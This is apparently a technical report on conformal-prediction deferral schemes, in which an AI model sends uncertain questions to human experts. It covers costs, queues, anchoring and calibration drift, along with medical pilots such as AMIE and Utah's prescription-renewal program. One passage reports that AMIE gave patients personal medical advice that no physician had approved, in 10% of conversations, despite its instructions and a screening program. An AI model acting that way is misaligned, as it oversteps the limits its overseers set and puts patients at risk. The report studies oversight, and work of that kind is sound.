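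In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024), participants labelled 16 images each, some of them artificially corrupted. On easy images, conformal sets were no better than showing the classifier's top label or a fixed number of labels. The sets did help with images unlike the classifier's usual data, especially when the sets were small. A shortlist may therefore be most useful on unfamiliar questions, but the calibration is also least reliable there.

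There is less evidence from professionals. Straitouri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jain and others, in which primary care doctors and nurses used a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. The tool improved the diagnosis in one of every eight to ten cases. This result supports giving clinicians suggestions, but it doesn't show that the other possibilities should be hidden from them. In the earlier radiology experiment, a list of possible diagnoses did not clearly raise physicians' accuracy.

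An operator could test the shortlist on its own experts by taking deferred questions with known answers and showing the full list for a random half and the shortlist for the rest. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% would take about 900 questions in each half. For many operators, always showing the full list would take less work than running this test.

### Whether the list steers the expert

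People may also stay too close to a suggestion they have seen, a tendency called anchoring. Showing the full list does not prevent anchoring if the display marks the Primary's top-ranked options.

In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people seemed to trust the lists about as much as they should have. On one task, they were told that the conformal set had a 92% chance of containing the right label, and they chose from it 92% of the time. On the other two tasks, they chose from it 95% of the time when the stated chance was 94%, and 99% of the time when it was 98%. People who always saw three labels relied on them slightly more than the stated chance justified.

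But a figure like 92% is an average over all cases, and Cresswell and colleagues warn that it may not hold for cases with long lists. In a deferral scheme, the expert sees only the cases where the list has more than one option. Suppose the shortlist misses the expert's choice on 10% of all questions, the Primary defers 40%, and every released answer matches the expert's. Then a quarter of the shortlists the expert receives would lack the expert's choice. An expert told that the lists were 90% reliable would trust them too much.

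Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that researchers who apply these methods occasionally mistake this kind of average for a statement about an individual case. They add that a set does not show how credible each option is, so its readers must find their own way to choose. Showing the Primary's scores would supply that information but would probably increase anchoring.

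Lists may also mislead people. On the object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries, blankets, buckets and phones. People who saw its suggestions tended to do worse on these objects than people who saw none. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

A simple precaution is to have the expert answer before seeing the Primary's suggestions. This is particularly important during calibration, because experts who know which answers the Primary scores highest may choose those answers more often. If they do, the recorded score gaps will be too small, the threshold will be too low, and the Primary will release more answers than it should.

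### Answers in free text

Overman and Bayati tested only multiple-choice tasks and say free text would need specially designed losses. The right loss depends on what the expert does with a deferred question.

The smallest change would be to have the expert choose among drafts. The Primary would write several replies, score them, and send the expert a shortlist of those within λ of the top score. For calibration, experts would pick the best draft for each past question, and the question would count as a miss if that draft was not on the shortlist. The Primary writes the drafts before the threshold is applied, so raising λ still only adds options, and the guarantee still holds.

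This loss only compares the drafts with one another, so if a patient with kidney disease asks about ibuprofen and none of the drafts warns against it, the best of them still has a loss of zero. Experts could instead score each draft against the reply they would have written, and the loss would be how far the best draft on the shortlist falls short of that reply. But if most of the drafts are poor, there may be no threshold that brings this loss within the budget. The expert therefore needs to be able to reject all the drafts and write a new reply. Deferred questions could then count as having no loss.

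*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing a choice among drafts. A model judges which of two replies people would prefer. If it favors one strongly enough, it picks that one, and otherwise it returns both for a person to decide. The loss is 1 if it picks the reply that people liked less, and 0 otherwise. The test data are 1,800 pairs of replies to 300 dialogues, some of them about emotional support. Combining several judges let the system decide more pairs itself at the same risk level. But because there are only two replies, the person always sees both when the system defers, so the test cannot show whether a shortlist would leave out a good draft.

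If the expert edits a single draft, the Primary needs a confidence score for that draft, because there is no second option from which to measure a score gap. The loss for a released draft could be the seriousness of the corrections the expert would have made, from 0 for changes of wording to 1 for correcting a dangerous error. A deferred draft would have a loss of 0. Counting changed words would work poorly, because deleting "not" changes one word but can reverse the advice. A stricter threshold can only move drafts from release to the expert, which can't increase the loss, so this loss suits conformal risk control.

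Anchoring is a greater worry when the expert edits a draft than when they choose from a list of labels. An editor has to notice what the draft leaves out, and may keep a sentence they would never have written. If this happens during calibration, the corrections will understate the loss and the threshold will again be too low. The experiments on lists give only indirect evidence of the effect's strength, since their participants chose labels and did not edit text.

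An expert who writes a reply without seeing the draft avoids the problem. The loss would then be 1 if the released draft would lead the user to do something materially different from what the expert advises, and 0 otherwise. Each calibration example would take a lot of work, because two good replies rarely use the same words and someone has to judge whether they differ in substance. That person would preferably be a second expert who does not know which reply came from the model.

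An operator could save money by having experts write answers from scratch for a random part of the calibration set and edit the model's drafts for the rest. Suppose the experts' answers differ materially from the model's drafts in 12% of the first group, but editors make corrections that serious in only 8% of the second. If the same standard is applied to both groups, the gap of four percentage points estimates the share of drafts that were bad but that the editors let through.

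## What deferring to people costs in money and time

When a person is the Guardian, nearly all of the running cost is the expert's time:

cost per question = Primary's cost + d × minutes per review × expert's pay per minute

Suppose a review takes two minutes and the expert costs the operator $100 an hour, or about $3.33 per deferred question. In Overman and Bayati's TruthfulQA test, with α at 0.10, GPT-4.1 served as the Guardian and received 621 of every 1,000 questions. Sending those 621 questions to the expert instead would cost about $2,070, while the whole system with GPT-4.1 cost about $0.41 per 1,000 questions. Even a model a hundred times as expensive as GPT-4.1 could answer all 1,000 for about $62.

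The two minutes and $100 are assumptions, and the total is proportional to each. Ren and colleagues needed about 14 seconds to label a simple robot task, and at that speed the reviews would cost about $240. If each question required 15 minutes with a patient's records, the reviews would cost about $15,500. An operator should time experts on deferred questions in particular, since these are probably harder than average and take longer.

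The 400 calibration labels would cost another $1,333. At α = 0.10, the scheme saves about $1,263 per 1,000 questions compared with having the expert answer everything, so it recovers the cost of the labels after a little over 1,000 questions. A service that received 1,000 questions a month and recalibrated every month would lose money. But if the expert has been answering every question until now, the operator may already have usable labels in its records.

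Cutting the calibration set from 400 to 300 examples would save $333, and in Overman and Bayati's tests it barely changed average accuracy or deferral. However, at α = 0.10 the standard deviation of the deferral rate across trials rose from 4.4 to 6.7 percentage points, which would offset some of the saving by making it harder to plan how many experts to have on duty.

The next table applies the assumed $3.33 to their results and treats the expert as exactly as accurate as GPT-4.1. The last column gives the added cost per additional right answer, compared with the row above.

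| Policy | Deferred per 1,000 | Cost of reviews | Right answers per 1,000 | Cost of each added right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0 | $0 | 559 | – |
| α = 0.25 | 277 | $923 | 621 | $15 |
| α = 0.20 | 343 | $1,143 | 672 | $4 |
| α = 0.15 | 449 | $1,497 | 714 | $8 |
| α = 0.10 | 621 | $2,070 | 766 | $11 |
| α = 0.05 | 789 | $2,630 | 806 | $14 |
| Expert for everything | 1,000 | $3,333 | 833 | $26 |

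An operator who can put a price on a wrong answer can use figures like these to choose α. If a wrong answer costs $20, lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 is worthwhile, but sending everything to the expert is not. Much of the cost of lowering α comes from short shortlists. If the expert saw the full list, each added right answer would cost only about $7.

### The smallest workload a risk budget allows

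A risk budget commits the operator to a minimum amount of expert work, however well the system chooses which questions to defer. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 was right on 83.3% of the questions and GPT-4.1 nano on 55.9%, a difference of 27.4 points. If nano answered everything, the average guardrail loss would be at least 0.274. Deferring a question can remove a loss of at most 1, so bringing the average down to 0.10 requires deferring at least 17.4% of the questions:

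d ≥ Guardian's accuracy − Primary's accuracy − α

The true minimum is somewhat higher, because nano also gets some questions right that GPT-4.1 gets wrong, and those questions do not reduce the loss. If the goal is only to match the expert, the minimum is the share of questions on which the Primary and the expert disagree, minus α. The operator can estimate that share from the calibration set before choosing a budget.

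| Test and Primary | α | Minimum deferral | Actual deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 17% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.05 | 22% | 79% |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 14% | 56% |
| MMLU, GPT-4.1 nano | 0.05 | 19% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 1% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.025 | 3% | 41% |

The last two columns differ mostly because the confidence scores rank questions poorly. Ideally, the score gap would be small only on questions that the Primary would get wrong and the Guardian would get right, but it is also small on many that the Primary would get right and on some that the Guardian gets wrong too. At α = 0.10 on TruthfulQA, it took three deferrals to gain one right answer. At the assumed rates, the reviews cost $2,070 per 1,000 questions, compared with about $580 if the ranking were perfect.

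Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a similar minimum for operators who want to limit the error rate among released answers. Let μ be the model's error rate on all questions, and let α now stand for the highest error rate the operator will accept among released answers. If the model releases a share p of its answers, the released errors make up at most αp of all questions. The deferred questions can account for at most 1 − p more. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

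deferral rate ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α)

In one of Kotte's examples, models pick out the names of people, places and organisations in news text. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%, so keeping errors among its released answers to 10% requires deferring at least 15.6% of inputs. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42%, which raises the minimum to 35.6%. By the same formula, GPT-4.1 nano would have to defer at least 38% of TruthfulQA questions.

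When every answer is either right or wrong, a system reaches this minimum only if every answer it defers is wrong. Any further deferral comes from confidence scores that rank some wrong answers above right ones. Such scores are common. Across eight datasets, the models that Kotte tested reported average confidence of 74–97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Combining several confidence scores improved the ranking only marginally. At strict error limits, the most successful of three calibration methods produced an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit. In the other cases, the operator would have to send everything to a person or accept more errors.

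### A better Primary

A more accurate Primary lowers the minimum workload and usually the actual workload. In Overman and Bayati's test, switching from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-4.1 mini cut deferral at α = 0.05 from 78.9% to 23.9%. With an expert as the Guardian, the same reduction would save 550 reviews per 1,000 questions, or about $1,833, while mini cost about 9 cents more than nano.

At a budget of 0.025, the system with mini deferred 41.2% of the questions and was about as accurate as GPT-4.1 alone (83.5% compared with 83.3%). With nano, the system deferred almost twice as many questions, even at a budget of 0.05, and was less accurate.

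An operator who pays for human review therefore has little reason to save money on the Primary. At $3.33 a review, a model that costs 10 cents more per question reduces the total cost if it lowers the deferral rate by more than three percentage points. A cheap Primary makes sense when the Guardian is also a model, because the saving is then a larger share of the total cost.

The reduction might be smaller with a human expert, who may share fewer of mini's errors than GPT-4.1 does. On questions where both models are wrong and the expert is right, the expert's labels would raise the threshold.

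### Waiting for an expert

Experts can review only so many questions an hour. Suppose a service receives 60 questions an hour, at random times, and has two experts who each take two minutes per review on average. Suppose also that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are long. The two experts can then handle up to 60 questions an hour between them, so the deferral rate is also the share of their time that they spend on reviews. By a standard formula for queues, the average wait before a review starts is

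2 minutes × d²/(1 − d²)

Lowering α from 0.10 to 0.05 raises d from 0.621 to 0.789 and the average wait from about 1.3 minutes to about 3.3 minutes. The workload rises by only about a quarter, but the wait more than doubles because the experts have less spare time to clear the backlog when several questions arrive together.

| Primary and budget | Deferred questions per hour | Average wait with one expert | Average wait with two experts |
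|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, α = 0.25 | 17 | 2.5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 nano, α = 0.10 | 37 | Keeps growing | 1.3 minutes |
| GPT-4.1 nano, α = 0.05 | 47 | Keeps growing | 3.3 minutes |
| GPT-4.1 mini, α = 0.05 | 14 | 1.8 minutes | 7 seconds |

One expert can handle only 30 questions an hour, so the backlog would grow with nano at the two tighter budgets as long as questions kept arriving. With mini, one expert would be enough. If every review took exactly two minutes, the waits would be roughly half as long.

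Waits can be much longer in busy periods than these averages suggest. If 90 questions an hour arrived for most of a morning, the wait at α = 0.10 would approach 13 minutes. At α = 0.05, the experts would receive 71 questions an hour and fall behind by 11 every hour. An unlucky calibration set can also lengthen the wait. In the TruthfulQA trials at α = 0.05, the deferral rate had a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, and a rate one standard deviation above average would raise the wait from 3.3 to 5.0 minutes.

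The need for spare capacity also raises the cost. Two experts on duty cost $200 an hour, but at α = 0.10 only about $124 of that pays for time spent on reviews. Unless they can do other useful work between questions, the operator pays $3,333 per 1,000 questions rather than $2,070. Having experts answer every question would require at least three of them, at $5,000 per 1,000. The scheme would still save money because it needs one fewer person on each shift, but a small reduction in the deferral rate may save nothing if the number of experts stays the same.

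### Deferring less when the queue is long

Conformal Arbitrage uses the same threshold whether nobody or twenty people are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, propose a rule that takes the queue into account. It puts a price on a wrong released answer, on a review, and on each time step that a question spends waiting. The system defers a question if

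chance that the model is wrong × cost of an error > cost of a review + expected cost of the extra waiting

In the main tests, an error carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25, and each step of waiting 0.03. One question arrives at each step, and the experts finish a review in 35% of steps, so they can handle at most 35 of every 100 questions. If waiting carried no penalty, the system would defer whenever the model's chance of being right was below 75%.

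The effect of the queue is easiest to calculate at the end of a run, when no more questions will arrive. If the queue is empty, a deferred question waits 1.9 steps on average, which adds about 0.06 to the cost of a review. The system then defers only if the model's chance of being right is below 69%. If four questions are already waiting, the new one adds about 13 steps of waiting and 0.40 to the cost, and the cut-off falls to 35%. The cut-offs are lower earlier in a run, because each deferral may also delay later questions.

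If a review costs $3.33, the four-to-one ratio of error cost to review cost puts an error at about $13. That might be reasonable for a shop's customer service, but a wrong drug dose can do far more harm. With a realistic price for such errors, the cost of a review would hardly affect the decision to defer, and the main limit on deferral would be how many questions the experts could handle.

#### Learning from delayed answers

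Saketos and colleagues measure the model's confidence by having it answer each question 20 times, taking the most common answer, and counting how many of the 20 answers match it. The system starts without a calibration set, so it has to learn as it runs how often the model is right at each level of agreement. It can learn this only from deferred questions, after an expert has answered them.

A simple running average can fail badly here. If the model happens to be right on the first few deferred questions at some level of agreement, the average is high and the system stops deferring questions at that level. It then receives no more labels for them, so it cannot correct the average. In one set of 100 runs with a simple average, the extra cost ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending largely on early luck.

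Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy, the lowest value reasonably consistent with the labels so far. With no labels the estimate is zero, so the system starts by deferring as much as the queue allows. As labels accumulate, the estimate rises towards the true accuracy, and the system releases more answers. Saketos and colleagues prove that the total extra cost of learning grows only slowly with the number of questions.

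One test used MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions, with Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Agreement among the model's 20 answers to a question was a poor guide to accuracy. Below full agreement, accuracy barely changed with the number of matching answers, and when all 20 matched, the model was right only 79% of the time. The table shows the extra cost over 100,000 questions, compared with the best rule someone could choose if they knew the true accuracies in advance. One unit is the cost of one wrong answer.

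| Rule | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Cautious estimate, less cautious version | 40 |
| Cautious estimate, standard version | 100 |
| Simple average | 2,237 |
| Considers the queue, but treats 60% agreement as 60% accuracy | 2,579 |
| Learns accuracy but ignores the queue (two versions) | 5,248 and 7,611 |
| Fixed confidence cut-off | 5,307 |

The fixed cut-off resembles the threshold in Conformal Arbitrage, but Saketos and colleagues set it by assuming that agreement equals accuracy, whereas Conformal Arbitrage would set it from labelled questions. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to this kind of threshold. The rule that considers the queue but makes the same assumption did about twice as well as the fixed cut-off, which better indicates how much considering the queue helps in this test.

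That benefit depends on how quickly the experts answer. When they finished a review in 20% of steps, the rules that ignored the queue kept it at its limit of eight questions 41–56% of the time, and their extra cost was more than 200 times that of the best rule. When experts answered every deferred question immediately, taking the queue into account made no difference.

Deferring fewer questions to experts shortens the queue but lowers accuracy. In a simulation with invented accuracies, Saketos and colleagues raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold. The average queue shrank from 2.8 questions to 0.2 and deferral fell from 50% to 23%, but the share of users who received a right answer fell from 91% to 81%. Making the experts faster, so that they finished a review in every step instead of in 20% of steps, raised accuracy from 77% to 99% and eliminated the queue.

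These accuracy figures assume that experts are always right. If experts were right on 85% of the questions, a review that costs 0.25 would be worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right was below 60%, instead of 75%, even with no queue. Expert mistakes would also corrupt the labels. When an expert was wrong and the model was right, the system would record a model error, lower its estimate of the model's chance of being right, and probably defer more than it should. The researchers also assume that all questions take the same average time to review, and suggest that future work allow for uncertain questions taking longer.

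The rule minimises total cost but does not keep the error rate or the guardrail loss within a budget. During a busy hour it releases answers that it would have sent to an expert during a quiet one, so two patients could ask the same question and only one reach an expert, because of how many others were waiting. An operator who promised a fixed risk would have to add experts at busy times or let the queue grow.

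A system can also reduce the expert's work by not asking about questions that resemble ones the expert has already answered. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026) represents each question as a point in space, with similar questions close together. For each answer, the system records the region enclosed by the questions that received that answer from the expert. If a new question falls inside one of these regions, the system answers it; otherwise it asks the expert. This could suit a help desk that receives the same few hundred questions repeatedly. Learning the regions reliably can take a very large number of questions, so the paper also proposes a simpler method based on distance from the centre of each group.

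### Reviewing where it changes the answer

All of these rules send experts the questions on which the model is most likely to be wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that experts should instead review the answers where a review would do the most good. They rank answers by

review value = risk of error × how easily a reviewer can fix it × severity ÷ cost of the review

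A pharmacist can correct a wrong dose in seconds by looking it up. If a patient's message describes a pain too vaguely for anyone to diagnose, a review may take ten minutes and leave the answer as uncertain as before. A system that defers by risk alone might send the pharmacist the vague message first. Deferring when the score gap is small has a similar weakness, since a Primary that scores two brands of the same drug about equally will defer the question even though either brand would do.

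To test the idea, Park and colleagues built a set of 720 answers to financial questions and scientific claims. Half of them contained a deliberate error, such as a changed number or an overstated conclusion. Reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Almost all of the answers they checked were wrong, whether the answers were ranked by risk or by review value. But the reviews fixed only about 43 of the 360 errors under the risk ranking, leaving 88.1%, compared with about 102 under the review-value ranking, leaving 71.6%.

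No people took part, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. An error counted as fixed if a program could correct it from the source data, and Park and colleagues chose the scores for severity and ease of repair. The review-value ranking caught 93% of wrong numbers, which scored highest for ease of repair, but none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied. Weighted by severity, the share of errors it left unreviewed was about 12 percentage points higher than with the risk ranking.

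The measure also doesn't count the benefit of withholding a wrong answer that the reviewer cannot correct. In medicine or law, stopping a dangerous answer is often more important than replacing it with a perfect one. An operator in those fields should count an answer as worth reviewing if the expert could correct it or recognise that nobody should act on it.

The argument fits well with learning to defer, which also bases deferral on how much the expert would improve the answer. Review value also accounts for the severity of the error and the time each review takes. If a two-minute review and a ten-minute review are equally likely to prevent equally serious errors, a busy expert should do the shorter one first. Conformal Arbitrage can include severity in the guardrail loss it uses to set λ, but it still chooses which questions to defer by their score gap.

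### Physicians behind medical AI

Two recent medical projects show how such reviews work in practice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a system from Google in which a physician reviews every case. A chatbot called AMIE asks the patient about symptoms and medical history, but has instructions not to give a diagnosis or personal medical advice. It then writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reads both, edits them if necessary, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

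Physicians sent AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of the trial's 60 scenarios with patient actors. Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Physicians spent slightly longer on AMIE's notes than on notes by nurse practitioners, physician assistants or less experienced doctors, probably because AMIE wrote more.

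An operator could save the same 40% by having physicians conduct 60% of the consultations in full and never see the rest. But reviewing every case lets physicians catch mistakes the model makes confidently. The operator could also combine the two savings. If physicians reviewed prepared notes for only 62% of cases, the deferral rate from TruthfulQA at α = 0.10, they would spend about 37% of the time that full consultations for everyone would take.

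Independent physicians judged that the reviewing physicians' edits did not improve AMIE's diagnoses in 93.3% of the scenarios, including 21.7% in which the edits made them worse. They considered the reviewing physician's decision appropriate in only half of the cases. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of the scenarios, according to an automated rating. Physicians may still be worth paying for as a safeguard against rare, serious errors, but 60 scenarios are too few to measure how often they catch one.

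In 10% of the conversations, AMIE also gave patients personal medical advice that no physician had approved, despite its instructions and a second program that screened its replies. The system was supposed to defer every case.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a test of AMIE with real patients who had urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. People supervised the conversations live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's physicians, although AMIE could not see patients' records. Live supervision is a sensible precaution in a first study, but if it occupies someone for the whole conversation, it saves much less time than reviewing a note afterwards.

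#### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah more closely resembles a deferral scheme. The state's agreement with the company Doctronic is dated 6 January 2026 (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Doctronic's AI handles requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. It can recommend renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the request to a physician, for instance because the patient needs new lab tests (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*). The AI may not issue new prescriptions or handle controlled substances, and in the first phase a licensed practitioner must authorise every request (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

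Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results for the first five months:

| AI's decision | Share of requests | Physicians agreed | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 9% wanted more information |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 69% | 31% thought it too cautious |

If the AI had issued all of its recommended renewals alone, a physician would have wanted more information first in about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%). A risk budget would limit roughly this rate if the physician were the Guardian. Almost 9% of all requests went to a physician unnecessarily. With perfect ranking, the AI would have sent about 26% of requests to a physician, nearly as many as it did send, but these would have included every request that the reviewing physicians wanted to look into.

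When the reviewing physician wanted more information, a second physician usually found the renewal appropriate. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises agreement from 91% to 97%. But this method favours the AI, because only the questioned renewals received a second opinion, and a second physician might have objected to some that the first approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent review.

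In the next phase, Doctronic plans to check a sample of 10% of cases. If it draws the sample from the renewals that the AI approves, physicians will see the 28% of requests that the AI passes on plus about 7% as spot checks, or about 35% in total. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review the AI's output for the first 250 patients. That is enough to notice frequent mistakes, but even if physicians found no serious errors in 250 cases, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as about 1.2%.

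After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have strong evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately. In April, the medical board called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use, Fierce Healthcare reports. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board. By October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

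## Whether the risk guarantee holds when the Guardian is a person

An operator who pays experts to back up a model will probably want to promise something in return, such as "no more than 10% of answers will differ from the pharmacist's". That 10% could mean several things:

- Averaged over all questions, and over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, the loss is at most 10%.
- With the one threshold the operator actually uses, the average loss over all questions is at most 10%, at a stated level of confidence.
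- Among the answers that the Primary releases, at most 10% are wrong.

Conformal Arbitrage supports only the first of these promises. The long-run loss at the one threshold an operator uses can exceed the budget, although Overman and Bayati sometimes describe their result more strongly, as a limit on the long-run frequency of undesirable events.

### The luck of one calibration

With 400 expert labels and a risk budget of 0.10, the calibration rule allows 39 misses if the expert's choice scores 1 and everything else scores 0. If the score gaps vary continuously, the true loss of the resulting threshold follows a beta distribution with parameters 40 and 361. Its mean is just under 10% and its standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. About 48% of calibration sets therefore give a threshold with a true loss above 10%, and about 9% give one above 12%.

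More labels would reduce the standard deviation, to about 0.75 points with 1,600 labels, but the chance of exceeding the budget would stay close to 50%.

The stricter calibration used for the KnowNo robots deals with this by allowing fewer misses. If it allowed 29 misses instead of 39, at least 95% of calibration sets would give a true loss of 10% or less. This limit is like setting a budget of 7.5%, which on TruthfulQA would raise the deferral rate from 62% to roughly 70%, judging by the results for budgets on either side of 7.5%.

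Monthly figures will still vary. If the true loss is exactly 10% and the service receives 1,000 questions a month, the observed loss will exceed 11.5% in about one month in twenty. An operator who reports monthly figures to a regulator should agree with the regulator in advance on how to treat such months.

### Errors among released answers

The gap between all questions and released answers is much larger, since the whole budget can fall on the answers the Primary releases. With a share d of questions deferred, the limit is

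largest average loss among released answers = α/(1 − d)

The next table applies the formula to the TruthfulQA results. Its last column shows how much less accurate the released answers were than GPT-4.1's answers to the same questions, calculated from the test in which the Guardian saw the full list.

| α | Deferral rate | Largest loss the budget allows among released answers | Measured accuracy shortfall among released answers |
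|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27.7% | 35% | 20 points |
| 0.15 | 44.9% | 27% | 17 points |
| 0.10 | 62.1% | 26% | 13 points |
| 0.05 | 78.9% | 24% | 10 points |

Cutting the budget from 0.10 to 0.05 barely lowers the ceiling, because the Primary also releases far fewer answers. The measured shortfall shrinks but is still twice α at the tightest budget, so a customer who was told "5%" and received a released answer would have been misled.

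Khosravi and Huo found the same gap with a different method that controls the loss over all questions. In a simulation with a 10% budget, the overall loss was 4.2%, but 14.7% of the released answers were wrong. On MedQA, the overall loss was 12.8%, and 20.6% of the released answers were wrong.

Limiting the error rate among released answers requires a different calibration rule, because this rate can rise with the threshold λ. Raising λ may send mostly correct answers to the expert, so the Primary's confident mistakes become a larger share of the answers still released.

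Kotte uses a step-by-step procedure like the one Jung and colleagues used for judging chatbot replies. A threshold passes if the error rate among the calibration answers it would release, plus a margin for sampling error, is within the limit. The simplest margin is

√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of released calibration answers and δ is the chance of failure the operator will tolerate.

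Testing many thresholds does not multiply the chance of accepting an unsafe one, because the procedure starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. It can only choose an unsafe threshold if it accepts the first unsafe one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ.

This promise needs many more labels. With 400 calibration questions and 62.1% deferred, only about 152 answers are released. At δ = 10%, the margin is 9.9 points, so meeting a 10% limit would require no errors among the 152. An exact binomial calculation is less conservative and would allow 10 errors, or 6.6%. To reduce the simple margin to 3.9 points, the operator would need 1,000 released answers, which would take about 2,600 labels at the same deferral rate.

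### When the expert changes

All of these guarantees assume that calibration and service are alike, and with a human Guardian that includes the expert's behaviour. Overman and Bayati point out that a model's scores can be partly random without breaking exchangeability. The same is true of a pharmacist who sometimes answers the same question differently, as long as the pharmacist is equally inconsistent in calibration and in service.

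An inconsistent Guardian still uses up the risk budget, because the Primary cannot match an answer that varies by chance. Khosravi and Huo simulated an unreliable checker by reversing some of its verdicts at random. When they reversed 20% of the verdicts, the error rate stayed within the 30% budget, but the share of answers the system released fell from 59.8% to 35.0%.

Systematic changes are a bigger worry. Overman and Bayati used no live experts, and neither Kotte nor Khosravi and Huo measured how an expert's judgement shifts over time, so any estimate of the size of these effects is a guess.

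Time pressure is probably the most common difference between calibration and deployment. Suppose experts spend five minutes on each calibration question but only two on each deferred question. If hurrying changes their answer on 8% of deferred questions, and 62% of questions are deferred, about 5% of all questions get an answer that the same expert would not have given with more time. The share of answers that differ from the careful expert's could then reach 15%, even though the risk budget is 10%.

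The guarantee still holds when the expert gets tired, as long as the calibration set includes that fatigue. If a quarter of questions arrive in the last three hours of a long shift, a quarter of the calibration labels should come from those hours. An operator who collects all the labels in short morning sessions will overestimate how well the expert performs in actual use.

When a new expert joins, the old labels reflect another person's judgement. A pharmacist trained on newer guidelines might reject many of the Primary's released answers that a predecessor would have accepted. Relabelling 400 questions at two minutes each takes more than 13 hours. If several pharmacists share the work, the operator can give each calibration question to whoever is on duty, but the budget then applies to the average over the rota, and one pharmacist might still disagree with far more than 10% of answers.

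The model may also influence the expert's judgement. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people who saw a model's suggestions tended to do worse on the objects it recognised poorly. An expert who reads the Primary's shortlists every day for a year might come to share some of its mistakes. At the next calibration, the expert's labels would match the Primary's answers more often, λ would fall, and the Primary would release more answers. The measured loss would stay within the budget even if the answers were getting worse. An expert who sees only the cases where the Primary is unsure may instead start to distrust it on everything.

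The best remedy is to collect calibration labels during ordinary work. The system could send the expert a random 5% of live questions each day, whatever their score gap, with the full list of options and no sign of why they were chosen. The labels would then come from the right people, at their normal pace and at all hours. This adds little work when deferral is already high. At a 62% deferral rate, about 31 of every 50 sampled questions would have gone to the expert anyway. But collection is slow, and a service with 1,000 questions a month would need eight months to collect 400 labels, by which time the oldest might be out of date.

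### When the questions change

There is a simple limit on how much damage new questions can do. If a share ε of questions comes from a new source and the rest still resemble the calibration set, the average loss is at most

(1 − ε)α + ε

If a new ward supplies 5% of a hospital's questions and α is 0.10, the loss can rise to at most 14.5%. If the whole mix of questions changes, this calculation gives no useful limit.

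Kotte tested that harder case by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, moving for example from news articles to social media posts, or from trivia questions to Google queries. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among released answers. Fixed thresholds missed it in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the model released almost nothing. But when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, only one of 409 certified thresholds missed its target.

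The transfers were an unusually severe test. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so any method would have needed to withhold many answers. According to Kotte, almost no threshold for these tasks could be certified at 10% even on the original data, so the change of dataset only partly explains the 14 failures.

Adjusting the threshold after each answer also failed on 14 of 16 transfers, at all seven step sizes tried. But the rule as printed seems to be backwards. It lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the model release more answers, since the model releases an answer when its confidence is above the threshold. The results fit this reading. On social media posts, the smallest model ended up releasing 99% of its answers, with an error rate of 53%, while in other runs the system withheld everything. The experiment is therefore poor evidence against adaptive thresholds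 in general.

Even reordering familiar questions can push risk above the guaranteed limit. Khosravi and Huo rearranged test questions so that difficulty changed over time in most of their streams. With a fixed threshold from conformal risk control, risk exceeded the limit in 36 of 160 streams. The same could happen at a hospital during flu season, when each question is ordinary but the mix of questions changes.

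### When no expert is free

The guarantee also assumes that the expert answers every deferred question. Many services would set a time limit and let the Primary answer if nobody has replied. The user would then get the Primary's top answer to some of the questions it was least sure about.

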